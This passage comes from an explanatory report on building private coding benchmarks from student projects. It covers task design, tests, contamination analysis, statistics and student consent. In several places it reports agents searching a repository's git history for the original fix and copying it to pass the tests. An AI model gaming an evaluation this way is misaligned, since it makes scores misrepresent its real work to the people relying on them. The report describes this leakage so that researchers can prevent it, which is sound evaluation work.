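If the original has ten modules and the agent creates eight, six of which match, then *P* is 0.75, *R* is 0.6 and F1 is 0.67. With the extra documents, the average F1 rose from 0.54 to 0.63, and F1 improved in 17 of 24 libraries. The improvement was statistically significant. A second measure, of whether the same functions and classes ended up together, did not change significantly.

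The libraries are public, so the agent may have remembered parts of their structure. Sas and colleagues argue that this cancels out because it applies to both conditions, but it could still make the documents look less useful than they would be for an unknown program. On the other hand, an agent that fixes a student project already has the code, and documents generated from that code mostly repeat what it could read there. They may save the agent some searching, but they cannot supply the team's intentions.

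### One task from start to finish

In this invented example, four students wrote a Python web application that people on campus use to lend each other tools. The repository has 310 commits, few tests and a README that explains how to start the program.

**Choosing a change.** The researcher looks through the commit history for a change that has one purpose and an effect that a test can check. Many commits don't qualify because they only adjust the layout or mix several changes. One called "booking fix + new colors" is promising because it stops two people from booking the same tool for the same days. The researcher takes the code from just before this commit as the starting point, separates the booking fix from the new colors, and uses the fix alone as the reference solution.

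The bug is in the comparison of dates. Suppose that someone has booked a tool from day *s′* to day *e′*, and another person wants it from day *s* to day *e*. The old code refuses the new booking only if its first day falls within the existing one (*s′ ≤ s ≤ e′*). But two bookings share a day whenever

*s ≤ e′ and s′ ≤ e*

**Writing the request.** The commit message is no use as a task, so the researcher writes a new one:

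> People can book a tool for days when someone else has already booked it. For example, if Ana has booked a drill from May 10 to May 14, Ben can still book it from May 8 to May 12. The program should refuse any booking that shares a day with an existing booking of the same tool, including the existing booking's last day. It should return status code 409 and leave the existing bookings unchanged.

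The text specifies the error code because the tests will check it. It also states whether the last day counts, since either choice would be reasonable. It does not mention the file or the faulty comparison.

**Fixing the environment.** The researcher puts the program in a container, an isolated copy of a system with everything the program needs, and fixes the version of every package. The email service's account has expired, so the researcher replaces the service with a small substitute. The container also needs a fixed date because the application refuses bookings in the past, and the tests would otherwise start to fail after May. The researcher keeps a list of these repairs for the published description of the task.

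**Writing the tests.** In each test, Ana has the drill from May 10 to May 14.

| Attempted booking | Correct response | Test on the old code | Test with the reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, May 8–12 | Refuse | Fails | Passes |
| New, May 8–16 | Refuse | Fails | Passes |
| New, May 14–16 | Refuse | Passes | Passes |
| New, May 15–17 | Accept | Passes | Passes |
| Ben moves his booking from May 20–22 to May 12–13 | Refuse | Fails | Passes |
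| Ana extends her own booking to May 15 | Accept | Passes | Passes |

As in SWE-bench, there are two kinds of tests, which the research organization Epoch AI calls "fail-to-pass" and "pass-to-pass". This task has three of each. The test in the second row catches a tempting but incomplete fix that checks only the first and last days of the new booking. That fix would refuse May 8–12 but still accept May 8–16, because May 8 and May 16 are both outside Ana's booking.

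The researcher runs the tests before and after the students' fix, as for a SWE-bench task, and repeats each run several times to catch tests that sometimes fail by chance. The training pipeline in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) also requires the original program to run.

These checks cannot show that the tests accept other correct solutions. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model write their tests, then had to loosen the tests for 25 of their 138 tasks by hand. One test, for example, required the exact wording of an error message when it only needed to check that the command failed. Tests can also be too loose. Theirs ran 75% of the changed lines on average, but only 2.5% in the worst case.

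**Having a second person solve it.** A programmer who has not seen the solution tries the task with exactly what the agent will get. She corrects the check for new bookings, but Ben's test fails because she has not changed the page for editing a booking. The students' fix covered that page, but the request mentions only people who "book a tool". The researcher adds a sentence about changed bookings and asks another person to try the task. If that person's solution passes and differs from the students' code, the tests do not depend on one particular way of writing the fix.

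Solving a task is a more demanding check than reviewing its text and tests. Such reviews left many faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The time the solver takes is also a useful measure of how hard the task is for a person.

### Hiding the answer from the agent

The students' fix is still in the repository's history, where an agent could find it. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) reports such a case with bluemonday, a Go package that removes dangerous code from web content. The agent looked for the original fix before editing anything. It found a commit with the same change and copied it almost line for line, and its solution passed the tests.

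Leaving later commits in a task's container can raise scores considerably. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that the containers for 300 tasks in several programming languages still held later commits, including the fixes. Some task descriptions also contained the pull request number, which helped agents find the fix. After the researchers removed the later commits, none of eight models scored higher. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 percentage points and Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0. Some of the decline may be ordinary variation between runs, but chance alone would rarely leave all eight models without a gain.

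Deleting the later branches is not enough, because Git, the program that records the history, can keep future versions in other places. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) lists tags and Git's log of past positions among them. Anyone who knows a deleted commit's identifier may also still be able to open it. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) therefore made Git erase the leftover data, checked that no later commit remained, and canceled the run if one did. It also removed links from the task text. A later review of 386 recorded runs still found five in which the agent had opened an older commit that changed the same file as the fix.

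The simplest protection is to delete the whole history and start a new one with a single commit. Cursor, the company behind one of the editors in *VibeCheck*, does this in its stricter tests and restores the original history only for grading. Most student projects lose little this way, because commit messages like "fix stuff" would not help an agent. But some tasks need the history. In *SWE-Time* (2026), agents must find the commit that introduced a bug, so they receive the history up to a cutoff chosen for each task.

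The researcher also has to check what the test preparation left behind. Python saves compiled copies of the files it runs, so a container where someone has tried the reference solution may still have a compiled copy of it. It is safer to build a fresh container from the old code and add the grading tests only after the agent has finished.

Web access is less risky for a private project than for a public one, because the fix should not be online. But the agent might find the instructor's starter code or another team's solution to the same brief. Cursor blocks network traffic except to approved sites for installing packages. It also prefers non-public repositories for its tests, partly because agents can then use their normal tools. Gloaguen and colleagues allowed web access and manually checked for cheating. They found none, and less than 1% of the agents' actions involved the web. For the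 tool-lending task, the researcher could install all packages in advance and turn the network off, since the task doesn't need it.

### Tests, rubrics and model judges

Tests are the obvious way to grade the booking task. They cost almost nothing to run and, as long as they are reliable, hold every agent to the same standard. But they check only the behavior that someone thought to test. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, had maintainers of open-source projects review solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks by models such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, mixed with the original human fixes. The maintainers judged many of the solutions that had passed the tests not good enough to merge. Tests can also miss differences in how code is structured. In *The Code of Theseus*, the design documents changed the structure of the rebuilt libraries but had no clear effect on the test results.

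A rubric is a list of qualities with a scale for each, and it can cover readability, structure or the quality of an explanation. The choice of qualities affects what the score means. In *Code-QA-Bench*, the score for an answer is

*(accuracy + completeness + specificity) / 15*

with each quality rated from 0 to 5. Agents with access to the code nearly always got close to 5 for specificity, because they named files and functions as a matter of course. An answer that was specific but entirely wrong and incomplete would therefore still get 0.33. A quality on which all agents get the same rating tells the researcher nothing about which is better.

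People can apply a rubric, but they need clear rules and some practice. The doctoral students at Duisburg-Essen had a list of definitions and experience with requirements, but still disagreed about much of the wording.

A model judge is faster than human raters and often more consistent. When Sas and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna rate the same documents three times, the consistency of a single rating was 0.86, where 1 is perfect. But a judge can make the same mistake every time, and they did not compare its ratings with human ratings. Zhang and colleagues didn't either, but they chose a judge from a different company than the models it assessed, which makes shared weaknesses less likely than in *VibeCheck*.

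For the booking task, tests should decide whether the agent succeeded. A researcher who also cares about code quality could add a short rubric with questions such as whether the agent wrote the date rule once or copied it into both pages. Two people can apply the rubric to a few dozen solutions, but a model judge would be more practical for several hundred, once the researcher has compared its answers with the two people's on a sample. The test results and rubric scores should stay separate, because a combined score could let tidy code make up for a booking system that still lends the same drill to two people.

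## Do agents do worse on private code, and does that prove contamination?

Agents often score lower on private code than on public code. Contamination would cause this gap, because a model can only recall what was in its training data. But harder tasks, tighter limits or worse tests would also cause it, so researchers have to rule these out before they treat a lower score as evidence of contamination.

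### The three parts of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro allows such a comparison because it has tasks from both kinds of code. Deng and colleagues work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models. They took their 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories:

| Part | Tasks | Repositories | Average per repository | Code | What Scale publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | 66 | Copyleft projects | Tasks and scores |
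| Held-out | 858 | 12 | 72 | Other copyleft projects | Neither |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | 15 | Startups' private code | Scores only |

The paper says that each repository contributes 50 to 100 tasks, but the commercial part averages only 15 per repository, so that range can only apply to the other two parts.

As in SWE-bench, the tasks come from past changes to each project. Deng and colleagues left out changes of fewer than ten lines. On average, the reference solutions change 107 lines in four files, compared with 33 lines in SWE-bench.

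Since commit messages are often incomplete or missing, people rewrote every task. They combined the original messages and discussions into a problem statement, then added a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names of the functions and classes that the tests expect. In one task, the agent has to add Google Books as a backup source of book data for Open Library, an online catalog. The requirements include the new function's name and a rule that the program should log a warning and skip the book if Google returns several matches.

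Professional engineers built the containers. Deng and colleagues ran the tests several times on each reference solution and dropped any task with inconsistent results. People then reviewed the tests that should go from failing to passing and removed any that were irrelevant or too broad.

Without the added requirements, when agents saw only the problem statement, GPT-5's success rate on the public tasks fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute this to valid solutions failing the tests because the agent doesn't know the names the tests use. A public and a private test set could therefore produce very different scores just because the tasks in one set have fuller descriptions.

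### Checking the limits before reading the gap

In their first report, from September 2025, Deng and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1's score fell from 22.7% on the public part to 17.8% on the commercial part, and GPT-5's fell from 23.1% to 14.9%. The report also gives GPT-5's public score as 23.3%, which matches the paper. They concluded that private code gives a more realistic measure of how well agents generalize.

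In a later version of the paper, GPT-5 scores 41.8% on the public part and 15.7% on the commercial part. Most of the apparent growth in the gap, from about 8 points to 26, is due to different limits.

The paper mentions a limit of 50 turns for its evaluations, but Deng and colleagues' project page lists four of the same public scores, including 42.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, under a limit of 250 turns and no cost limit. GPT-5's 41.8% very probably comes from runs with these looser limits too. The paper's appendix also gives public scores for runs limited to 50 turns and $2 per task. These match the scores in the first report, and the commercial scores for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 at medium effort have not changed since that report, so the commercial runs probably had the tighter limits.

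| Model | Public, 250 turns | Public, 50 turns and $2 | Commercial | Gap with matching limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 41.8% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 points |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | not given | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | not given | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not given | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 points |
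| GPT-4o | not given | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 points |

About 16 points of GPT-5's 26-point gap disappear when the limits match. Looser limits raised Claude Sonnet 4's score on the same public tasks by 25 points, far more than any gap in the last column. The tight limits evidently stopped many runs early. GPT-5 never submitted a change in 73% of its failed runs under those limits.

### The latest commercial scores

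Newer models do much better on the commercial part. On September 14, 2026, Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, copied the scores from Deng and colleagues' commercial leaderboard, which did not yet include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. The top four models ran in mini-swe-agent, as they did on the public leaderboard, so at least the scaffold has the same name on both.

| Model | Public | Commercial | Gap | 95% margin of the gap |
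|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 points | ±6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 points | ±7.1 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 points | ±7.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 points | ±7.0 |

The last column combines Scale's margins for the two scores as the square root of the sum of their squares. Claude Opus 4.6's gap could easily be due to chance. The other gaps are larger than their margins, but those margins are calculated as if every task were independent, which makes them too narrow for tasks from so few repositories.

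The gaps of some other models are harder to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran in mini-swe-agent on the public part but in an older scaffold on the commercial part. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the public part and 23.4% on the commercial part, a gap of 22.5 points, while the newer Opus 4.6 has a gap of only 4.8 points. If contamination were the main cause, Opus 4.6 should have at least as large a gap, because its training data probably includes more recent public code. A change in scaffold or limits seems a more likely explanation for the smaller gap.

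Run-time leakage may also have raised the public scores. In March 2026, a user of mini-swe-agent reported that the containers for SWE-Bench Pro held each project's full history, including the fix. In a test with Claude Opus 4.6, the agent exploited this in 21 of 100 tasks. The maintainers closed the report within a week, but Scale has not published which version of mini-swe-agent it used for the leaderboard. If the containers for the commercial projects did not have the same flaw, the leak would widen the gap between public and commercial scores even if none of the tasks were in the training data.

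### Secret code and secret tasks

A test set can be secret even though its code is public. *SWE-bench-secret* (Kio, 2024) hides which tasks are in the test. Kio collected 457 tasks from three popular GitHub repositories, two of which have more than 37,000 stars. Researchers never receive the tasks. They submit an agent, Kio's system runs it, and they get back the results with the project names removed.

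This prevents developers from tuning an agent to the test, but a model could still have trained on the public code and fixes, as with the held-out part of SWE-Bench Pro. For the evaluation, Kio therefore prioritized tasks from 2024, which were newer than most models' training data at the time.

Because of time and cost, Kio ran only 58 of the 457 tasks. Both agents used GPT-4o:

| Agent | Earlier score on public tasks | Score on 58 secret tasks | Solved, 2024 tasks | Solved, 2022–2023 tasks |
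|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 18.33% | 1.72% | 1 of 29 | 0 of 29 |
| AutoCodeRover | 19.00% | 3.45% | 2 of 29 | 0 of 29 |

The scores fell by about 16 points, and Kio gives exposure to training data as a possible reason. But if exposure explained the drop, the agents should have done better on the older secret tasks, which GPT-4o could have trained on. They solved none of those and only a few of the newer ones.

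Differences between the projects may explain the results better than the tasks' years do. All the solved tasks came from one repository, which supplied 27 of the 29 tasks from 2024. Kio deliberately left that repository out of the older tasks, so comparing the years also means comparing different projects. The numbers are also so small that, even if the year made no difference, AutoCodeRover's two successes would both fall in the 2024 half about a quarter of the time.

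Both the code and the tasks in *IDE-Bench* are secret. Its eight repositories had never been on the web, and each has ten tasks, such as adding a feature, fixing a bug or making a program faster. The programs include a game engine service, a document translator and a network traffic analyzer. Agents have tools to search and edit code and to test web applications, but they cannot read the grading tests.

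*IDE-Bench* reports results for 15 models, with five attempts per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved the most tasks on the first attempt (87.5%), followed by GPT-5.2 (85.0%), which solved 95.0% at least once in five attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43.6% on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. Its score on private code was about twice as high, but that doesn't show that it had trained on the private programs.

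Other private tasks are much harder. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from private company codebases, on work such as billing, taxes and moving customers to a new system. The best result was 38.8%, for Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. This is 49 points below the older Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on *IDE-Bench*, though both benchmarks use private code. Differences in tasks and grading can evidently produce larger gaps than any in SWE-Bench Pro.

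Some newer benchmarks release some of their tasks and hold out the rest. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* releases 24 of its 100 tasks and holds out 76. All 100 use open-source code, but experts wrote the requests, and the reference solutions to the held-out tasks stay sealed. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) has agents build web products through a series of feature requests, and releases eight of the 17 products. Its agents do not start from an existing project, so the main thing that can leak is the test material.

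These designs keep different things secret, so a gap can reflect different kinds of exposure:

| Test set | Project code | Reference solution | Task text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, public | Public | Public | Public |
| SWE-Bench Pro, held-out | Public | Public | Secret |
| SWE-bench-secret | Public | Public | Public issues, secret selection |
| *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, held-out | Public | Secret | Secret |
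| SWE-Bench Pro, commercial | Private | Private | Secret |
| *IDE-Bench*, when tested | Private | Private | Secret |

A gap between the first two rows could show that developers had trained or tuned their models on the released tasks. It could not show that a model had learned the original fixes, since these are public in both rows. A gap between the public and commercial parts could include the effects of training on the tasks, learning the fixes, and familiarity with the project.

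### What else can cause a gap

Even when the limits match, public and private tasks can differ in many ways. Deng and colleagues sensibly used only the public part for their detailed analysis, to avoid leaking the commercial code, so readers have little information about how similar the two parts are.

Difficulty is the most obvious difference. On the public part, models did worse as the number of files in the reference solution rose. If the startups' tasks involve more files, even a model that had seen neither part would score lower on them. In the paper, Deng and colleagues attribute the lower commercial scores to how hard it is to find one's way around company code. The scores fit that explanation, but they also fit the one in their first report, where they presented the drop as evidence that models are worse at problems they have not seen.

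The mix of programming languages matters too. In the public part, most models do relatively well in Go and Python, while results in JavaScript and TypeScript range from almost 0% to over 30%. As an invented example, suppose that an agent solves 40% of Python tasks and 20% of JavaScript tasks, whether or not the code is public. If the public set has equal numbers of both, the agent scores 30%. If only a fifth of the private tasks are in Python, it scores

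*0.2 · 40% + 0.8 · 20% = 24%*

Contamination does not cause the six-point gap. A researcher can remove the gap by comparing scores within each language, or by giving the languages equal weight in both sets. Both methods work only if each language has enough tasks, and a set of ten student projects may have only two or three in JavaScript.

Documentation is harder to adjust for. Deng and colleagues say the repositories they selected are well documented, but a young company may have documented little of its code, and a student team may have documented less. The people who rewrite the tasks also have less information when there is no public discussion of a bug, and they can supply missing requirements only if they notice the gap.

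Faulty tests can create a gap or hide one. If a share *b* of the tasks is broken and no agent can solve those, an agent that would solve a share *s* of sound tasks scores

*(1 − b) · s*

If an agent solves 60% of the working tasks (*s* = 60%), it scores 54% when a tenth of all tasks are broken and 42% when three tenths are. That 12-point difference is larger than most gaps in the latest comparison. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. The measured gap between the public and commercial parts understates the true gap if the commercial part has a smaller share of broken tasks, and overstates it if the share is larger.

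An agent may do worse on private code because a company can use its own libraries and conventions, which the model has to learn from the code. A model that scores lower for this reason has not necessarily memorized anything about the public projects. It may just know the popular frameworks they use, as any experienced programmer would. This is still a real weakness in an agent meant for private code, so the lower score is the useful one when choosing an agent for that work. But anyone measuring contamination has to subtract the part of the gap that comes from unfamiliar libraries and conventions.

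### Comparing two models' gaps

A researcher can control for these differences by also running a model that cannot have seen the public tasks. If the private tasks are harder, this model should do worse on them too. The researcher can then check whether the gap between public and private scores is larger for the model that may have seen the public tasks.

With invented numbers:

| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Gap |
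|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly exposed | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Trained before the public tasks appeared | 50% | 40% | 10 points |

Exposure cannot explain the older model's 10-point gap, so the researcher attributes 10 points of the newer model's 15-point gap to differences between the tasks. The remaining 5 points may be due to contamination. Economists call this method difference in differences.

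Written out, the gap of model *m* is

*gap(m) = d(m) + e(m)*

where *d(m)* is how much harder the private tasks are for that model, apart from exposure, and *e(m)* is how much exposure raises its public score. For a newer model *A* and an older model *B*,

*gap(A) − gap(B) = [d(A) − d(B)] + [e(A) − e(B)]*

The result equals *e(A)* only if *d(A) = d(B)* and *e(B) = 0*.

The second condition requires model *B* to be older than the public fixes, not just the benchmark. SWE-Bench Pro appeared in September 2025, but its fixes were public before then, so a model from early 2025 could have trained on them. If it did, its gap would be partly due to exposure, and subtracting that gap would understate the newer model's contamination. The method is therefore easier to use with public tasks from the past few months, because many available models are older than those tasks. It also requires that neither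 model has seen the private tasks.

The first condition is harder to check. A newer model is usually better, and the private tasks may not be harder for it by the same number of points as for an older one. If the private tasks involve more files and newer models have improved most at handling many files, then *d(A)* is smaller than *d(B)*, and the comparison underestimates contamination. If newer models have improved mainly on the kinds of tasks common in public projects, the comparison overestimates it.

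The result also depends on whether the scores are compared by difference or by ratio. In the example, the older model's private score is 80% of its public score. If the same ratio held for the newer model without exposure, its private score of 45% would correspond to a public score of 56.25%. The unexplained part of the gap would then be 3.75 points rather than 5.

The choice between subtracting gaps and using ratios matters much more when scores are close to 0% or 100%. GPT-4o, the oldest model that Deng and colleagues tested with tight limits, had a gap of 1.3 points, compared with 10.2 for GPT-5 at high effort. Subtracting one from the other leaves 8.9 points, but GPT-4o solved only 4.9% of the public tasks, so its gap could not have exceeded 4.9 points. Using ratios reduces the unexplained part to about 4.5 points. Even that figure depends on about ten commercial tasks that GPT-4o solved.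 If it had solved three fewer, its score would have fallen by a larger proportion than GPT-5's, reversing the sign of the result. GPT-4o may also have trained on some of the public fixes.

Very high scores cause a similar problem. By October 2026, Scale Labs listed three models at about 99% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, the repaired version of the public part. Exposure can hardly raise a score that is already so high. Comparing the 99% with Muse Spark 1.1's 51.5% on the commercial part wouldn't make sense either, because the models and the state of the tests both differ.

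All four runs need the same scaffold, limits and number of attempts. The scaffold also has to suit both models, because one designed for the newer model may hold back the older one, perhaps more on large private projects than on small public ones. Blocking run-time leakage matters too, because a newer agent may be better at finding a fix in the project's history, and the researcher would mistake that fix for something the agent had learned in training.

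The comparison is more convincing with several older models. If three unexposed models of different strengths all have gaps of about 10 points, the newer model would more plausibly have had a similar gap without exposure. If their gaps are 2, 10 and 18 points, an extra 5 points in the newer model's gap is weak evidence of contamination.

A researcher can also make the public and private tasks more alike from the start by dividing one pool at random and publishing half. The two halves should then be equally difficult on average, so *d(m)* is close to zero for every model. The scores of today's models on both halves provide a baseline, and a gap that appears only in models trained after the release would be good evidence that publication affected the scores. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* would allow this check later, but its released part has only 24 tasks, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 20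 points at a score of 50%.

### When 150 tasks count as 41

Another problem with student projects is that a researcher usually has many tasks from only a few projects. For example, an agent that cannot start a project's database may fail all ten tasks from that project. The tenth failure then adds little information about how the agent would do on other projects.

Statisticians measure this with the within-project correlation, *ρ*. It is 0 if two tasks from the same project are no more alike than two from different projects, and 1 if an agent always solves either all of a project's tasks or none. With *m* tasks per project, the design effect is

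*1 + (m − 1) · ρ*

Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative. For 15 projects with ten tasks each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 · 0.3 = 3.7, so the 150 tasks count as about 41. At a score of 50%, the 95% margin is

*1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5 / n)*

For a score of 50%, the margin of error is 8 points with 150 independent tasks but 15 points with 41. With 41 tasks, the agent's true score on private student projects could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%.

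At an average score of 50%, a correlation of 0.3 means that the success rates of individual projects have a standard deviation of 27 points. An agent would solve about a quarter of the tasks in some projects and three quarters in others. The 0.3 is only an assumption, but differences between projects can be large. In the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, some repositories had resolve rates below 10% for all models, while certain models solved more than half of the tasks in others.

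Adding more tasks to the same projects helps very little:

| Projects | Tasks per project | Total tasks | Count as | 95% margin at a 50% score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 150 | 41 | ±15 points |
| 15 | 40 | 600 | 47 | ±14 points |
| 50 | 3 | 150 | 94 | ±10 points |
| 150 | 1 | 150 | 150 | ±8 points |

If results for tasks from the same project have a correlation of 0.3, tasks from 15 projects are worth at most 15 / 0.3 = 50 independent tasks, however many the researcher writes. Writing three tasks for each of 50 projects would be better, though finding 50 suitable private projects may be harder than writing the tasks.

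By the same calculation, the public part of SWE-Bench Pro is less informative than its size suggests. If results within a repository have a correlation of only 0.1, its 731 tasks from 11 repositories count as about 97 independent tasks, and the 276 commercial tasks from 18 repositories count as about 113. The margin of error for the gap between their scores would be nearly 14 points at scores around 50%, which is larger than three of the four gaps in the latest comparison. This wider margin applies to conclusions about public and private code in general. Variation between projects matters less if the question is only how an agent does on these 29 repositories. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* largely avoids the problem by taking its 100 tasks from 87 projects.

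Running an agent repeatedly on the same tasks is also no substitute for testing it on more projects. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) ran an agent with a small open model eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent failed 83 tasks in all eight runs and solved 10 in all eight, so only the other 35 showed any variation. When Nguyen repeated the evaluation, the total score changed by 1.17 points. Such stability can make a score seem more precise than it is, because tasks from other projects might produce a quite different score. Specific Labs' 640 runs, for example, cover only ten tasks, each run eight times in each of eight configurations.

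Comparing two models' gaps has one advantage here. Both models attempt the same tasks, so a project that is hard for both affects both scores. The researcher can calculate the difference between the two models in each project, then compare the average difference in the public projects with that in the private ones. Suppose that this difference varies between projects with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 15 public and 15 private projects, the 95% margin is

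*1.96 · √(15² / 15 + 15² / 15) ≈ 10.7 points*

The 5 points in the example could then easily be due to chance. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 70 projects on each side. A researcher with projects from a single course could detect a very large contamination effect, but not one of the size that the evidence from public benchmarks suggests.

Nguyen recommends calculating the uncertainty from whole repositories instead of single tasks, and checking whether the result holds when any one repository is left out. If removing one student project shrinks the gap from 8 points to 2, that project accounts for most of the gap.

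The rules for excluding tasks also have to be set before anyone sees the scores. Otherwise, researchers may look for faults in the private tasks that every agent failed and remove some of them, without examining the public tasks as closely. Nguyen simulated comparisons between equally good agents, using a rule meant to declare the new agent better in at most 2.5% of cases. When the simulation dropped the worst tasks after the outcomes were known, the rule declared the new agent better in 32% to 41% of cases.

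## What is lost and gained by keeping the test code private?

When student projects are kept private, readers have to trust that the researcher followed the rules for excluding tasks, even if those rules were set in advance. Readers could check this themselves if the tasks were public, but the researcher may have no right to show them the code because it usually belongs to the students.

### Who owns coursework

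At the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, students own the software they write for a course, whatever resources they use. According to UMBC's *IP Policy FAQs* (2021), faculty may copy and distribute a student's assignment only if they have written permission, a statement in the syllabus implies permission, or the use is fair under copyright law. For code written in a paid research job, the employment contract applies instead.

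Other universities set different limits on how they can use student work. The University of Minnesota leaves the copyright in coursework with the student, but it may require students, as a condition of enrolling, to let it reproduce, distribute or otherwise use their work. Wilmington University's *Intellectual Property Policy and Students* lets the university mark, modify and keep the work as the course requires, but any other use needs the student's written consent. The University of Waterloo's *May I post examples of my students’ work on my course shell* allows copies for academic purposes, but instructors must ask the student before putting the work online.

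These rules mostly concern copying and publishing, and it is unclear how they apply to sending a program to an AI company. This might count as copying for an academic purpose, but the copy is then stored on the company's servers under its terms. The safest course is to ask the students for permission.

Getting permission for a team project means asking every member. Minnesota's policy notes that US law gives joint authors equal ownership of a work and equal rights to use it, so one member's permission might be enough for some uses. But the others would have good reason to object if they found out afterwards. The University of Sheffield's *Student-created content and intellectual property* says that silence is not consent and recommends keeping a record, such as an email. Uploading a project to an external site also requires separate permission for any code by other people, including material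 that staff made for the degree program.

Requiring every team member's consent reduces the number of usable projects. If each student independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, all four members of a team agree in 0.9⁴ = 66% of cases, which leaves about 39 of 60 projects. The real loss may be smaller because teammates often think alike, but students who don't answer add to it.

### What the students have to agree to

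A student who agrees to "research use" may picture a professor reading the code, not a company receiving it hundreds of times. The request should therefore describe what will happen. For an invented study, it could read:

> We would like to use your team's program to test AI coding agents. We will turn it into small programming tasks and send the code to Company A and Company B, which run the agents. Under their current terms, they may keep it for 30 days and will not train on it. We cannot delete their copies ourselves. We will publish scores and short descriptions of the tasks, but not the code. You can withdraw until June 1, when we first send the code. Your instructor will not learn what you decided, and it will not affect your grade.

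If the researcher wants to let outside reviewers read the code or test next year's models on it, the request has to include that too. The withdrawal date matters because the researcher can delete a project from the test set at any time but can't take back what a company has already received.

Permission to test an agent also does not include permission to train one. In England, the Department for Education's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* (2023) says institutions must not let anyone train AI on pupils' original work without consent or a copyright exemption. Consent must come from the student, or from a parent or guardian if the student is under 18. *DfE's updated AI and education policy*, a note by the law firm Freeths on the 2025 revision, reports that this advice still stands. The department wrote the policy for schools and colleges but considers many of its points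 relevant to other stages of education.

Ownership rules do not solve the problem of the instructor's power over students. A student who is waiting for a grade or hoping for a reference may not feel free to refuse to let their code be used. A syllabus clause may give the instructor legal permission, but a student who needs the course to graduate can hardly turn it down. It is better to ask after grades are final and to have someone other than the instructor collect the answers. That person should also ask each student separately and never tell a team who refused, because members who want to take part can put a lot of pressure on one who does not.

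### Names in the files and in the history

Git stores the author's name and email address with every commit. Starting a new history with a single commit, which keeps the agent from finding the fix, also removes these. The files can still contain private information. A student team may have filled its test database with classmates' names and phone numbers, listed its members on an "About" page, or left the password to a paid service in a settings file. If the team worked for a real client, the files may also include the client's customer data.

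The Department for Education advises people not to enter anything that identifies someone into a generative AI tool, and the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, warns that such tools can put privacy at risk in education. The researcher can replace real names and numbers with invented ones of the same form and then rerun the tests, since a test may expect a particular name. The researcher also needs to have any passwords and access keys canceled as well as deleted, because someone may already have copied them.

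Cleaning a project also removes its commit dates and its authors' names. The dates help show that the code is newer than a model's training data, and the names show whom to ask about copies. The researcher therefore has to keep the original somewhere safe and give the agents only the cleaned version.

### How a private set stops being private

Testing commercial models means sending them the code. If four models each attempt ten tasks per project five times, 15 projects require 3,000 runs, and each project is sent in whole or in part up to 200 times.

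What happens to student code entered into an AI service depends on the service's terms. The Department for Education wrote in October 2023 that most generative tools train on what users enter, though some let users opt out. An official training text, *Module 4 Use cases of Generative AI in education Transcript*, recommends that teachers put other people's copyrighted material only into systems that their institution provides and that do not train on prompts.

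The same model can have different terms depending on whether the researcher uses a personal chat account, a business account or an API. The researcher has to read the terms for the exact service and account to find out whether the company trains on the code by default, how long it keeps the code, whether its staff can read it, and whether clicking a feedback button or reporting a fault changes any of this. Terms also change, so it makes sense to save a dated copy before each round of tests.

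With an editor such as Cursor, both the maker of the editor and the provider of the model may receive the code. The researcher then has to check both companies' terms, because strict terms at one do not restrict what the other may do with the code.

Outsiders can't verify a company's promise not to train on the test code. A canary string can sometimes expose a broken promise, and giving each company a different string would show which one the leak came from. Researchers can avoid this risk only by running models with public weights on their own machines, but this leaves out the commercial models that many readers care about most.

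A researcher can limit the damage by keeping the reference solution and the grading tests on their own machine. Using a commercial model as a judge often removes this protection, because the judge may need the reference solution. Even if the researcher never sends the solution, the company will still have the agents' own attempts, some of which will be correct.

If one company trains on the test code it received and another does not, the first company's next model has an unfair advantage. That model would then look better at programming on the test, and readers would have no reason to doubt the result, since the code was supposedly private.

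A set can also wear out without any training. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, point out that developers often tune their scaffolds on parts of SWE-bench, which can fit the scaffold to the quirks of that benchmark. The same can happen with secret tasks if developers learn their scores and try again. Suppose that a developer submits *k* versions of an agent that are all equally good, and that their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of *σ*. The expected score of the best one is

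*true score + aₖ · σ*

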